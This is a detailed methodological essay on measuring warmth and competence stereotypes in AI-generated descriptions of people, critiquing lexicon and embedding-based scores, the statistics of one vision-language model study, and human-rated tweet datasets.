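Some of the ratings suggest that people were partly judging how pleasant a word is. "Debilitating" has a warmth score of −2, and "varicella" (chickenpox) has a score of −1.62. In an audit of bias about disability, a sympathetic account of someone's illness could therefore make the person look cold. But warmth ratings sometimes differ from sentiment. "Grief" has a warmth score of 2, presumably because people associate it with comforting one another.

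The competence scores depend on the emotion lexicon even more directly, because Mohammad used its dominance ratings instead of collecting new ratings of competence. Psychologists usually count assertiveness as part of competence, which gives this choice some support. But dominance seems closer to assertiveness than to ability, and a person can be skilled without being in control.

In Mohammad's analysis of tweets, those mentioning doctors had lower competence scores than those mentioning nurses, although people rate the word "doctor" itself high in competence. Mohammad explains that people often mention doctors when they feel powerless, such as when they can't get an appointment. If so, the low score reflects the writer's situation, and an auditor would be wrong to treat it as a judgement of doctors' skill.

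Dominance ratings also correlate with valence. *Ousiometrics* (2021), a study of the main dimensions of word meaning, reports a correlation of about 0.49 in the first version of the NRC VAD Lexicon. The correlation in an older lexicon by Warriner and colleagues is about 0.72. Mohammad suspected that some raters for the older lexicon had not understood the difference between dominance and valence. He described the correlation in the NRC lexicon as slight, but *Ousiometrics* disputes that description.

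The correlation of 0.49 between valence and dominance means that valence accounts for 24% of the variation in dominance, which is enough to matter. Words of Warmth uses a later version of the lexicon, for which the correlation may differ. If it is the same, and valence roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero, removing the neutral words would raise the correlation to just under 0.6.

A sentiment score and a competence score from this list will therefore tend to correlate somewhat, even for texts that don't mention ability. An auditor who finds a correlation can't attribute all of it to how the model describes people, because some of it comes from the word ratings.

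Even when valence and dominance are correlated, a gap between groups in valence need not come with a gap in dominance. *PoKi* (2020), a study of poems by children, used the same emotion lexicon and also found that the two were correlated. Girls' poems had a higher average valence than boys', but the difference in dominance was not statistically significant. These are poems by each group rather than descriptions of it.

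Direction scores from the expanded lists also correlate with sentiment. When Nicolas and colleagues used the lists to score people's descriptions of 43 groups, the correlation between direction and sentiment was above 0.73 for sociability, morality and ability, but only 0.41 for assertiveness, which includes both "confident" and "aggressive". For the first three qualities, direction therefore adds fairly little to sentiment. Representativeness adds more, because it shows which quality the words are about.

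### How well the lists work on sentences

Mohammad argues that automatically expanding a word list is risky because near-synonyms such as "slender" and "skinny" can give quite different impressions of a person. As evidence, Mohammad says that *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) found that the expanded list did not capture warmth and competence effectively. The paper gives only limited support for this, since it tested word counting on single adjectives. The same researchers ran a more direct test in 2022.

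In that test, Fraser and colleagues used sentences that crowd workers had written to express stereotypes about 22 groups, with about 54 per group. They used earlier surveys to determine whether people see each group as warm or cold and as competent or incompetent. The expanded list gave the same combination as the surveys for 45% of the groups, and a model that scores whole sentences did so for 82%. The surveys put 12 of the 22 groups in the "competent but cold" category, so always choosing that category would have been more accurate than using the word list.

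Some of the expected answers were uncertain because the surveys used slightly different names for the groups, but coverage was clearly a serious problem. About 60% of the sentences contained no word from the warmth list, and 63% contained none from the competence list. Lists that cover 84% of people's one-word descriptions of a group can still miss most of the sentences people write about it.

The 2024 paper compared ratings of ten occupations with adjectives from the people who gave the ratings, sentences by crowd workers, answers from ChatGPT, and tweets. For the adjectives, a sentence-scoring model usually matched the ratings better than word counting did. Using the sentence-scoring model, Fraser and colleagues found rank correlations with the sociability ratings of 0.56 for ChatGPT's answers and 0.43 for the crowd workers' sentences, and a negative correlation for the tweets. With only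 ten occupations, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual convention, so the differences between sources are uncertain.

Even a perfect counting method might not have matched the ratings. Farmers ranked last for assertiveness in the ratings but second when the model scored the adjectives people used to describe them. Fraser and colleagues think people took "assertive" to mean pushy when they rated farmers, but described them in their own words as "hard-working" and "strong", which the model scored as assertive.

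### What word counting misses

A plain word count ignores negation, so "never friendly" counts as friendly. An auditor could add a negation rule like VADER's, but it would not catch every case. In the 2022 test, the sentence "They are poorly educated and prone to criminal behavior" got a positive competence score because of "educated". Entries for whole phrases might help. Mohammad's download page for Words of Warmth, *The NRC Words or Warmth (WoW) Lexicon* (2025), lists about 5,000 of them.

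Sarcasm is harder to detect, because the words are favourable. One tweet in the 2024 study reads "Accountants are super fun haha", which any list would probably score as sociable. Sarcasm may be a smaller problem in language model text, unless the prompt asks for jokes or social media posts.

Many words also have more than one meaning. In the 2022 test, a sentence comparing someone to an evil scientist got a positive warmth score because the list treats "like" as a sign of sociability. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske give the example of "setup", which is on their morality list because it can mean framing an innocent person. If a model wrote about one group's computer setups more often than another's, that group could get a lower morality score. The raters for Words of Warmth considered the most common meaning of each word, which should make such errors rarer but can't prevent them. Some lists also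 rate nouns that name social groups, which creates a problem that a later section covers.

As with the regard classifier, errors are most serious when they are more common in texts about one group, and word lists could make such errors because texts convey ability in different ways. "She found a mistake that three other auditors had overlooked" is strong praise for an accountant, but it has no adjective for ability, and a list might count "mistake" as a sign of incompetence. Fraser and colleagues partly avoided this problem by keeping only tweets in which an adjective followed "are", because earlier research suggests that people tend to express stereotypes in abstract terms such as adjectives. An auditor of reference letters can't do the same without discarding much of the evidence, because a good letter describes what a person has achieved. If a model listed men's achievements and merely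 called women capable, a word list could give the women the higher competence score.

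## Scoring warmth and competence with text embeddings

A word list can't score a sentence that contains none of its words. An embedding model avoids this problem by converting any text into an embedding, a fixed number of coordinates that place texts with similar meanings close together. An auditor can then measure how close a description is to words such as "capable" and "skilful", even if the description uses neither word.

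An embedding is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow from the centre of a space to a point. The space usually has hundreds of dimensions, but angles between arrows work as they do in two. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how close two embeddings are, depends only on the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

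Whether two texts get similar embeddings depends on how developers trained the model. Older word embeddings such as GloVe place words together if they tend to appear in similar contexts, while many newer models learn from pairs of whole sentences. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) gives the example that a model trained to match paraphrases may not place a question near its correct answer, because the wording is so different. Few embedding models learn specifically to distinguish warmth from competence, so an auditor has to find that difference in embeddings built for other purposes.

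### A direction as a scale

Overall similarity mixes many traits. In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) point out that dolphins and alligators are similar in size but differ in intelligence and in how dangerous they are. To isolate size, they subtract the embedding of "small" from that of "large". An animal's position along the resulting direction gives an estimate of its size.

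They used three words at each end of a scale and averaged the nine differences between opposite words, so that the scale depended less on any particular word. They then compared the resulting positions with people's ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and size. The median correlation was 0.47, but correlations ranged from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for the cost of cities. The intelligence scale matched people's ratings for some categories but not others. A scale can therefore capture a trait, but an auditor has to test each scale.

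### Axes with two ends

In 2021, Fraser and colleagues applied this idea to the stereotype content model. They took 155 of the seed words for warmth and 128 for competence from Nicolas, Bai and Fiske's lists, and computed:

warmth axis = average embedding of warm words − average embedding of cold words

competence axis = average embedding of competent words − average embedding of incompetent words

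Most warm and cold words describe people's character, so they have a lot in common. The subtraction cancels much of what they share and leaves the contrast between them. For any other word, Fraser and colleagues find the combination of the two axes that comes closest to its embedding. The amount of each axis in that combination is the word's score on that axis.

They tested the method on 3,159 words from the expanded lists, leaving out the seed words. With the best of five embedding models, the sign of the score matched the list's label for 85.0% of the warmth words and 85.8% of the competence words. The imbalance in the expanded lists, which have more than twice as many cold words as warm ones, makes these figures less impressive. If the test words had the same proportions, calling every word cold would be right about 70% of the time, and calling every word competent about 64%.

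Fraser and colleagues' second test, which was closer to a bias audit, used stereotypical words that crowd workers had supplied for 24 groups that psychologists had also studied. They averaged the embeddings of each group's words. For 67% of the groups, the average had the combination of warmth and competence that earlier research predicted. Always guessing "competent but cold" would have been right for just under half of the groups.

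Some of the mismatches came from the words being scored. Earlier research placed Arabs low on both warmth and competence, but the method scored them as competent, probably because words such as "dangerous" and "violent" imply an ability to act. The score may describe those words correctly, but an auditor would be wrong to read it as a sign of respect.

### From words to sentences

In 2022, Fraser and colleagues extended the method to sentences. They put each seed adjective into the template "These people are always …" and embedded the whole sentence. A single adjective specifies only one of the two dimensions ("friendly" describes warmth but not competence), so they also tried pairs that specify both, such as "smart and friendly" or "stupid and cruel".

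Most of the information in a sentence embedding has nothing to do with warmth or competence, so the chosen version reduces each embedding to ten dimensions that help predict the labels. The table compares this version with a simpler one that averages the embeddings of the words in a sentence. In the last two rows, a method has to get both warmth and competence right.

| Test sentences | Sentence embeddings | Averaged word embeddings |
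| --- | --- | --- |
| "These people are always friendly" | 97.9% | 92.3% |
| "These people are never friendly" | 95.8% | 7.7% |
| "These people are always friendly and smart" | 84.4% | 65.3% |
| Two adjectives in more varied wording | 78.7% | 61.4% |

Averaging the words gets almost every negated sentence wrong, because "always" and "never" make little difference to the average. The sentence embeddings handle negation well, a clear advantage over plain word counting.

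The three researchers also ranked 235 adjectives for warmth and competence. The method's scores correlated with their combined rankings at 0.87 for warmth and 0.86 for competence, about as closely as the researchers' rankings correlated with each other. But each test sentence contained a single adjective in the familiar template, and the researchers had designed the method they were judging. The result is good evidence that the axes order adjectives sensibly, but weaker evidence that they can score a paragraph.

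### Axes with one end

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, developed a different version to score models' descriptions of people in pictures. They represented competence by six words ("competent", "confident", "capable", "efficient", "intelligent" and "skillful") and warmth by another six ("friendly", "well-intentioned", "trustworthy", "warm", "good-natured" and "sincere"). They used no words for coldness or incompetence.

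They average the embeddings of the warmth words and scale the result to a length of 1, which gives a direction u_w. The competence words give u_c in the same way. The cosine between the two directions is d. For a text with embedding x, they then calculate d_w and d_c, the dot products of x with u_w and u_c. (A dot product multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds the results. If both vectors have a length of 1, it equals their cosine.)

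An auditor could use d_w and d_c as the scores. But if the two directions overlap, a text about competence would get some credit for warmth merely because the two sets of words are similar. Choi and colleagues therefore treat each embedding as a mixture:

x = α_w u_w + α_c u_c + a remainder at right angles to both

Taking the dot product of each side with u_w and then with u_c gives two equations:

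d_w = α_w + d·α_c

d_c = d·α_w + α_c

Solving them gives the warmth and competence scores:

α_w = (d_w − d·d_c) / (1 − d²)

α_c = (d_c − d·d_w) / (1 − d²)

Suppose d is 0.7 and a description has d_w = 0.5 and d_c = 0.4. Its warmth score is 0.43 and its competence score is 0.10, so a small difference in similarity becomes a large difference in scores. If rewording the description raised d_c to 0.5 without changing d_w, its similarity to the warmth words, the warmth score would fall to 0.29.

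The scores thus depend heavily on d, but Choi and colleagues don't report its value or say which embedding model they used. Both sets consist of favourable words for people's character, so d is probably well above zero. The value of 0.7 is only an illustration.

### What the formula removes

Two further consequences follow from these formulas, although Choi and colleagues derive neither. The first concerns general positivity. The warmth score is the dot product of x with this vector:

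(u_w − d·u_c) / (1 − d²)

This vector is at right angles to u_c, because their dot product is (d − d) / (1 − d²) = 0. The warmth score therefore measures what distinguishes the warmth words from the competence words, and leaves out what the two sets share. If both sets are close to general words of praise, the score excludes much of that positivity.

A vector midway between u_w and u_c is a natural guess for the direction of general praise. Its cosine with u_w is √((1 + d)/2), but its cosine with the direction that α_w measures is only √((1 − d)/2).

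| d | Cosine of the midway vector with u_w | Cosine with the direction measured by α_w |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

If embeddings spread evenly in all directions, these cosines are also correlations. With d = 0.7, a sentiment score that perfectly tracked a text's position along the midway vector would then account for 85% of the variation in plain similarity to the warmth words, but only 15% of the variation in α_w. The same would hold for competence. Choi and colleagues report almost no correlation between VADER and α_c, which may be partly because the formula has already removed most of what the two had in common.

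This calculation assumes that general praise lies exactly midway between the two directions. If it lies partly outside the plane they define, its correlation with both kinds of score will be lower. The two sets of words may also overlap for another reason, for example because they all describe personality, and the formula would then remove that shared meaning instead of general praise.

### A negative correlation by construction

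The second consequence concerns the correlation between the two scores. Suppose again that embeddings spread evenly, meaning that they vary by the same amount in every direction and that their positions along perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. The correlation between two scores then equals the cosine between the directions they measure. Apart from a scaling factor, these are u_w − d·u_c for warmth and u_c − d·u_w for competence. Their dot product is:

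d − d − d + d³ = −d(1 − d²)

Each vector has a squared length of 1 − d². Dividing the dot product by this gives a cosine of −d.

With d = 0.7, warmth and competence scores would therefore correlate at −0.7 even if the texts contained no stereotypes, because each score subtracts part of the text's similarity to the other set of words. The plain similarities, d_w and d_c, would correlate at +0.7 for the same texts. In this case, both correlations come from the choice of formula and are not evidence of how a model describes people.

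Real embeddings are not spread evenly. Fraser and colleagues (2021) note that contextual embeddings are particularly uneven, which is one reason they began with simpler word embeddings. If texts differ mainly in how favourable they are overall, the correlation will be less negative and may become positive. It reaches zero when the variance along the midway direction is (1 + d)/(1 − d) times the variance along the direction from competence to warmth, which is 5.7 times when d = 0.7. An auditor can check this by measuring both variances in the texts.

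The same effect can distort group gaps. Suppose the average embeddings of two groups' texts differ in a random direction, perhaps because the texts mention different clothes. With d = 0.7, the warmth and competence gaps would have opposite signs about three times in four, which an auditor could easily mistake for a mixed stereotype. In Choi and colleagues' results, the gaps between blue-tinted and red-tinted pictures have opposite signs for all eight models. This could reflect a real stereotype about colour, but the formula tends to produce opposite signs even without one.

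Axes with two ends don't remove this problem if the axes overlap. Fraser and colleagues' original method also solves for a combination of two axes, so it has the same tendency. This may be related to the negative correlation between warmth and competence that they noticed when they moved to sentences, which was one of their reasons for trying pairs of adjectives.

### Opposites lie close together

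Using only high-end words causes a separate problem, because words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates why with the sentences "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". The two adjectives fit into the same sentences, so a model that learns from context gives them similar embeddings. "Competent" and "incompetent" also appear in similar sentences, mostly about people and their work.

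*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) cites research that found the same problem in newer embeddings from transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Negation can also have little effect on cosine similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between two long sentences that differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Negating one of the sentences raises the cosine to 0.98.

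A high similarity to competence words may show only that a text is about competence. Suppose "She is incompetent" has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with those words and "She has a red coat" has one of 0.2. A score based only on these similarities would rank the insult higher. If the sentences' similarities to a set of incompetence words were 0.8 and 0.2, subtracting those from the competence similarities would give −0.2 for the insult and 0 for the sentence about the coat, which is the right order.

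Grand and colleagues tested how much the second end of a scale matters. When they used only the words for more of a feature, such as "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.18. With only the words for less of it, the median was zero. They used older word embeddings and scored things such as animals and cities, so the loss could be smaller for a modern sentence model scoring descriptions of people. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that six favourable words are enough.

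Choi and colleagues' word lists also suggest that their competence direction partly reflects topic. To find words related to competence in the descriptions, they discarded those with a cosine between −0.5 and 0.5. The remaining words include "job", "profession" and "something", none of which indicates whether someone is competent.

The problem is less serious if the texts contain only praise. An auditor might then use similarity to the competence words as a rough measure of representativeness. A higher score for men would mean that the model wrote more about men's abilities, not that it described men as more able than women.

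### Better ways to find a direction

The simplest remedy is to include words for the low end of each dimension and subtract their embeddings from those of the high-end words, as Fraser and colleagues do. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) calls it usual to average the differences between pairs of opposites, and uses human ratings to improve the resulting directions. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) instead embeds each adjective in contexts that bring out the contrast with its opposite. Auditors can also use more than six words per dimension, as *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) does with the categories of a large dictionary.

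Another option is to learn the direction from labelled examples. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity was a poor guide to whether two words were synonyms or opposites, but that classifiers trained on a model's internal activations could distinguish them.

In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) took this approach to warmth and competence. They had three language models write messages from imaginary users with traits such as "caring" and "unintelligent". They trained simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activations whether the intended trait was high or low in warmth or competence. The best classifiers were right for about 80–90% of messages for warmth and 75–85% for competence.

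These figures depend on readers seeing the intended traits in the messages, so Deas and McKeown asked four annotators to compare pairs of messages and choose the warmer or more competent writer. The annotators' ratings correlated with the intended traits at 0.70 for warmth and 0.57 for competence. The method scores the apparent warmth and competence of a message's writer, so an auditor would need to train and test new classifiers to score descriptions of other people.

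### Checking the scores against people's ratings

Choi and colleagues do not report comparing their warmth and competence scores with human ratings, but Ayesh and colleagues' collection would make that possible. On the competence scale, 47% of its sentence–target pairs fall at the low end and 43% at the high end, so it contains many of the insults that a score with only one end might misplace. One tweet asks believers to leave so that a meeting can continue "for the grown ups only". Readers see an insult to religious people's competence, although the tweet contains no obvious word for incompetence.

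If the competence score α_c measures whether a sentence describes someone as competent or incompetent, it should rise steadily with the competence ratings. If it mostly reflects whether the sentence is about competence at all, sentences that call someone brilliant and sentences that call someone useless will both score above neutral ones. The correlation between α_c and the ratings could then be close to zero, so an auditor should also plot the scores against the ratings or check whether the scores rise with each rating's distance from neutral.

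Human ratings could also show whether the formula creates a false contrast between the dimensions. If people's ratings of warmth and competence rose together while α_w and α_c moved in opposite directions, the formula would be the likely cause. Comparing the ratings with the plain similarities, d_w and d_c, would help to confirm this. If d_w and d_c matched the ratings better, the formula would have removed something that readers consider part of warmth or competence.

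People disagree about competence, so comparing an embedding score with other methods on the same data is a better test than expecting it to match the ratings perfectly. Ayesh and colleagues trained a classifier that came within one point of the competence rating, on a seven-point scale, for 86% of the test sentences. Always giving the most common rating came within one point for 60%. An embedding score that did little better than 60% after conversion to the same scale would be hard to justify.

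Most of these sentences are hostile or partisan tweets, many of them about politicians. A score could separate insults from compliments in these tweets and still fail to distinguish between two model-written descriptions that both contain mild praise. An auditor should therefore also have people rate a sample of the generated texts, with enough texts for each group to check whether the gaps in the scores match the gaps in the ratings.

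## A study that found almost no correlation

Choi and colleagues scored the same texts for sentiment with VADER and for warmth and competence with their embedding method. The sentiment scores were almost uncorrelated with the competence scores and only weakly correlated with the warmth scores. The researchers conclude that sentiment and the two embedding scores measure different aspects of stereotypes, but their published results don't rule out other explanations.

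### The pictures and the descriptions

The study tested vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Choi and colleagues made sets of pictures showing the same scene with a different person in it. For each of 181 occupations, they had GPT-4 suggest actions, and an image generator drew an Asian man in white clothes performing five of them. The generator then redrew each picture to show a man and a woman from each of six racial groups, and made additional versions with blue and red clothes. This gave 180 pictures per occupation (5 actions × 2 genders × 6 racial groups × 3 colours). If an automatic check rejected any of the 180, they dropped the occupation. That left 102 occupations and 18,360 pictures.

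Choi and colleagues then gave each picture to eight models with the request "Describe this person objectively." They chose this wording because it doesn't suggest a situation or a set of answers. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Llama 3.2, InstructBLIP, Pixtral and Qwen 2.5). Where possible, the researchers turned off the randomness in word choice. Each of the 146,880 descriptions got a VADER score, a warmth score and a competence score.

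The matched pictures can still differ in facial expression, posture and brightness, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the results. If the image generator tends to draw women smiling and men frowning, a model that described every picture accurately would write more pleasant descriptions of women. The sentiment gap would then come from the image generator rather than the model.

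### What the correlations mean

VADER sentiment scores had a correlation of 0.014 with competence scores and 0.189 with warmth scores. Squaring these figures shows that sentiment accounts for about 0.02% of the variation in competence scores and 3.6% of the variation in warmth scores.

Both correlations have a p-value below 0.001, meaning that if the true correlation were zero, chance would produce a correlation this far from zero less than once in a thousand times. With this many texts, such a p-value is very little evidence of a strong relationship, because even a tiny correlation can produce it. Chance correlations between unrelated scores are typically about 1/√n in size, where n is the number of texts. For 146,880 texts, this is 0.0026, so any correlation above about 0.009 would have a p-value below 0.001. With 100 texts, the correlation would have to be about 0.32.

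Even this calculation is too generous because it treats every description as independent, although each scene appears in 36 versions and eight models describe every picture.

The p-value implies that Choi and colleagues combined the descriptions from several models, probably all eight. A correlation of 0.014 reaches p < 0.001 only with about 55,000 texts or more, and each model wrote 18,360.

Combining data from several models can hide a correlation that exists within each of them. Suppose sentiment and competence correlate at 0.3 in each of two models, but one model's descriptions average 1.1 standard deviations higher on sentiment and 1.1 lower on competence. The correlation across both models would be almost zero. Such differences are plausible because a model that writes long, pleasant descriptions will get VADER scores close to 1 whatever it says about competence. Separate correlations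 for each model would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only one figure for each score.

The scoring formula may also have weakened the correlation, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. A text's plain similarity to the competence words equals its competence score plus d times its warmth score, where d is the cosine between the two sets of words. If embeddings spread evenly in all directions and d is 0.7, the correlation between VADER and plain similarity would be:

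(0.014 + 0.7 × 0.189) / √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.20

With d = 0.9, the correlation would be about 0.42, so a simpler competence score might have produced a weak or moderate correlation. But even a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained, so the formula is probably not the only reason the study found a correlation near zero.

The texts themselves may matter more. A model that follows the request for objectivity will write mostly about clothes, posture and surroundings, so there is little praise or criticism of the person to score. VADER then adds up the ratings of whatever rated words appear in the description, while the embedding reflects all of its wording. Scores that respond to different incidental details will hardly correlate, even if they would agree much better on reference letters.

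### Why more significant results don't make a score more valid

Choi and colleagues made 19 comparisons for each model: three between colours, one between men and women, and 15 between racial groups. For each comparison they used a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference in score within matched pairs of pictures is too large to attribute to chance. Across the eight models, this makes 152 tests for each score.

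| Score | Significant differences (p < 0.05) | Share of 152 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment (VADER) | 77 | 51% |
| Competence | 105 | 69% |
| Warmth | 106 | 70% |

Chance alone would produce about eight significant results per score if the descriptions did not differ, so all three scores reflect real differences in the texts. Choi and colleagues count each significant result as a stereotype and describe the warmth and competence scores as effective at capturing stereotypes.

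But a significant result shows only that two sets of descriptions have different scores. A program that counted the word "she" would find an enormous difference between men and women in every model, but it would not be a good measure of stereotypes. Every word can influence the embedding scores, including words for clothes and perhaps the word "woman" itself, so these scores can pick up such differences in many ways. VADER ignores most of these words. Finding more significant differences is therefore an advantage only if separate evidence shows that the score measures warmth or competence.

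The count also gives too much weight to race. The 15 racial comparisons for each model come from only six averages, so one group with an unusual average can produce up to five significant results.

### Gaps between men and women

The results for gender are easier to interpret as effect sizes than as counts. In 9,180 pairs of pictures, only the person's gender differs, apart from any accidental changes. Dividing each published t-statistic by the square root of 9,180 gives the average difference as a multiple of the standard deviation of the differences. In the table, negative numbers mean descriptions of men scored lower.

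| Model | Sentiment | Competence | Warmth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 11B | −0.07 | −0.38 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | −0.04 | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | −0.09 | −0.37 | 0.28 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | −0.09 | −0.21 | 0.37 |
| Pixtral 12B | −0.16 | −0.41 | 0.19 |
| Pixtral Large | −0.08 | −0.29 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

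The largest competence gap, −0.41, means the woman's description had the higher score in about 66% of pairs, if the differences roughly follow a bell curve. The largest sentiment gap, −0.16, corresponds to about 56%. With so many pairs, even a gap of 0.02 is close to the threshold for statistical significance.

Sentiment and competence scores were lower for men in all eight models, although the competence gap for Qwen 7B was too small to distinguish from zero. Warmth scores were higher for men in seven models, and the gap was highly significant in six of them. In the eighth, Qwen 7B, women scored significantly higher. Choi and colleagues overlook this reversal in their summary of the results.

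An auditor using only VADER would therefore have reported the same direction of bias as the competence score showed, even though the two scores were almost uncorrelated across texts. The auditor would also have missed the opposite gap in warmth. For colour, descriptions of people in blue had higher sentiment and warmth scores than descriptions of people in red in every model, but lower competence scores. Over all 152 comparisons, the sentiment gap had the same sign as the competence gap in 103 and the same sign as the warmth gap in 80, just over half. Yet across individual texts, sentiment correlated more strongly with warmth than with competence.

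### Opposite gaps in warmth and competence

The gender results reverse the usual human stereotype, in which women are warm and men are competent. They also differ from some other findings about vision-language models. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* (2024), the model LLaVA responded to 476,160 generated pictures of people in 141 occupations. For White, Asian and Indian people, its responses consistently contained more competence words for men than for women, and nearly twice as many for White male doctors as for White female doctors. Girrbach and colleagues, cited by Hirota (2025) in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, found that models such as LLaVA tend to apply "friendly" to women and "arrogant" to men.

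These studies used other models and prompts, so they don't prove Choi and colleagues' results wrong. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) also uses a different scoring method. It counts the competence words from Nicolas, Bai and Fiske's word lists and divides by the length of the text, after removing common words such as "the". Choi and colleagues criticise this approach for ignoring context. That is a fair objection, but a word count lets an auditor see which words produced a gap.

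The formula for the embedding scores could explain the opposite gaps. With d = 0.7, it would produce them about 75% of the time even if the differences between two groups' texts were random. In the published results, the signs are opposite in 111 of the 152 comparisons (73%), including seven of the eight gender comparisons. (One of the 111 is probably a misprint, because it contradicts the same model's other results.) The match between the two percentages may be a coincidence, since the comparisons overlap and the true value of d is unknown. But because random differences could produce opposite signs this often, the signs are weak evidence of mixed stereotypes.

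The same doubt applies to the results for race, although some look plausible. In all eight models, descriptions of Asian people scored higher on competence and lower on warmth than those of Middle Eastern people. The high competence and low warmth scores for Asian people match the stereotype that surveys find in the United States. The Middle Eastern result fits less well with earlier research, which placed Arabs low on both dimensions.

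Choi and colleagues also looked for the words most typical of each group, which gives a more direct view of the texts. They kept words whose embeddings were close to the warmth or competence words, and calculated for each word w and group a:

PMI = log₂(P(w | a) / P(w))

Here P(w | a) is the word's frequency in descriptions of the group and P(w) is its frequency in all descriptions. A PMI of 0 means the word is equally common in both. A PMI of 1 means it is twice as common in descriptions of the group.

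They say that these words support the finding that men scored lower on competence. But the examples they give for men are "distinguished", "responsibility" and "intellectual", while those for women are "graceful", "elegant" and "beauty". Most readers would probably take the men's words as stronger evidence of competence. The full lists support the competence score better, since "competent" is typical of women in four of the models.

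A form of "confident" also appears among the typical words for women in all eight models. "Confident" is one of the six words that define the competence direction, so frequent use of it would probably raise women's competence scores. It could also lower their warmth scores, because the formula subtracts part of the similarity to competence words from the warmth score. But the word might describe only how women stand or look at the camera in the generated pictures, so a single difference in how the models describe posture could produce both gaps.

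In the lists of warmth words, "warm" is typical of women in six models, including four in which men scored much higher on warmth. The word may sometimes refer to lighting or clothes, since the lists also include "hot", "heated" and "fluffy". If so, the embedding score may partly measure physical warmth. However, "friendly" is less ambiguous and is typical of men in four models, which gives the score some support.

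### Independent measures or a faulty one

Choi and colleagues interpret the low correlations to mean that sentiment and stereotype content are independent, and recommend using both kinds of score. Their interpretation is correct in the limited sense that VADER can't stand in for the embedding scores for these descriptions. But the two kinds of score complement each other only if both are valid. A random number generator would also be uncorrelated with VADER, and adding it to an audit would not make the audit more complete.

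Choi and colleagues also suspect that safety training distorts the sentiment scores. Developers train models to avoid a negative tone on sensitive subjects, so a model might write pleasantly about every group while still treating the groups differently. On this view, warmth and competence scores are less affected because they depend on the content of the model's description of a person.

This hypothesis is reasonable and would explain why the sentiment gaps were mostly smaller than the other two. But the gaps could also be small because VADER ignores most words in a description and compresses the scores of long, positive texts. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing versions of the same model before and after safety training, but Choi and colleagues used only models already trained to follow instructions about pictures. It is also unclear why safety training would not affect warmth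 and competence, since a model that avoids negative remarks will presumably avoid calling people cold or incompetent.

The hypothesis also weakens the argument for independence. If safety training has made the tone of most descriptions similar, there is little variation in sentiment for any other score to correlate with. Sentiment and competence might then be closely related in text from a model with less safety training.

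Human ratings could help settle these questions, but the study doesn't include any, even in its appendices. Nobody appears to have replicated the study since it came out in May 2025, or to have added a human check in a later version.

Researchers could run such a check inexpensively by taking a few hundred pairs of Pixtral 12B's descriptions, replacing words such as "she" and "man" with neutral ones, and asking people which person sounds more competent. If the competence score is valid, people should choose the woman clearly more often than the man. If they choose each about equally often, the gap probably comes from the score. Asking the same people which person sounds warmer would test the warmth gap. If people also rated individual descriptions, as they rated tweets for Ayesh and colleagues, researchers could find out whether VADER is unrelated to perceived competence or only to the competence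 score.

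## Human ratings that found a strong correlation

Choi and colleagues used programs for every score, whereas people scored the texts in W&C-Sent, a dataset that Ayesh and colleagues published in July 2026. Its sentiment labels correlated strongly with ratings of trust (0.72), sociability (0.73) and competence (0.61). But the texts were tweets about politicians, which differ from neutral descriptions of pictures in several ways that could affect the correlations.

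### The tweets and their labels

About nine in ten of the 1,633 sentence–target pairs come from a 2016 collection of tweets labelled for stance, which is whether the writer supports or opposes a given target. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) describes the labelling. Crowd workers first judged each tweet's stance. A few months later, crowd workers saw each tweet without its target and labelled the tone as positive, negative or neutral.

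Ayesh and colleagues picked out the tweets about people and asked new raters to score, from −3 to 3, how trustworthy, sociable and competent the writer made the target look. They used mostly different raters for each dimension. A rater who dislikes a politician may give low marks for everything, which would make the dimensions look more closely related than they are. Using separate raters removes this effect, although an insulting tweet can still influence all the raters in the same way.

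The old sentiment labels could be compared with the new ratings for the 854 pairs that had the same target in both datasets. The published counts show 594 such pairs about Hillary Clinton and 260 about Donald Trump, which add up to 854. The correlations with sentiment therefore seem to come entirely from tweets about two politicians, with none about a social group.

The table gives the rank correlations. The last two rows use all 1,633 pairs.

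| | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Stance | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Trust | | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Sociability | | | 0.68 |

With 854 pairs, the margin of error for the sentiment correlations is about 0.03 to 0.04 either way, so the lower correlation for competence is unlikely to be due to chance. Squaring that correlation gives 0.37, which means sentiment leaves 63% of the variation in the competence ranking unexplained. Two groups described in the same tone could therefore still differ in how competent they are made to seem.

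### Villains count as competent

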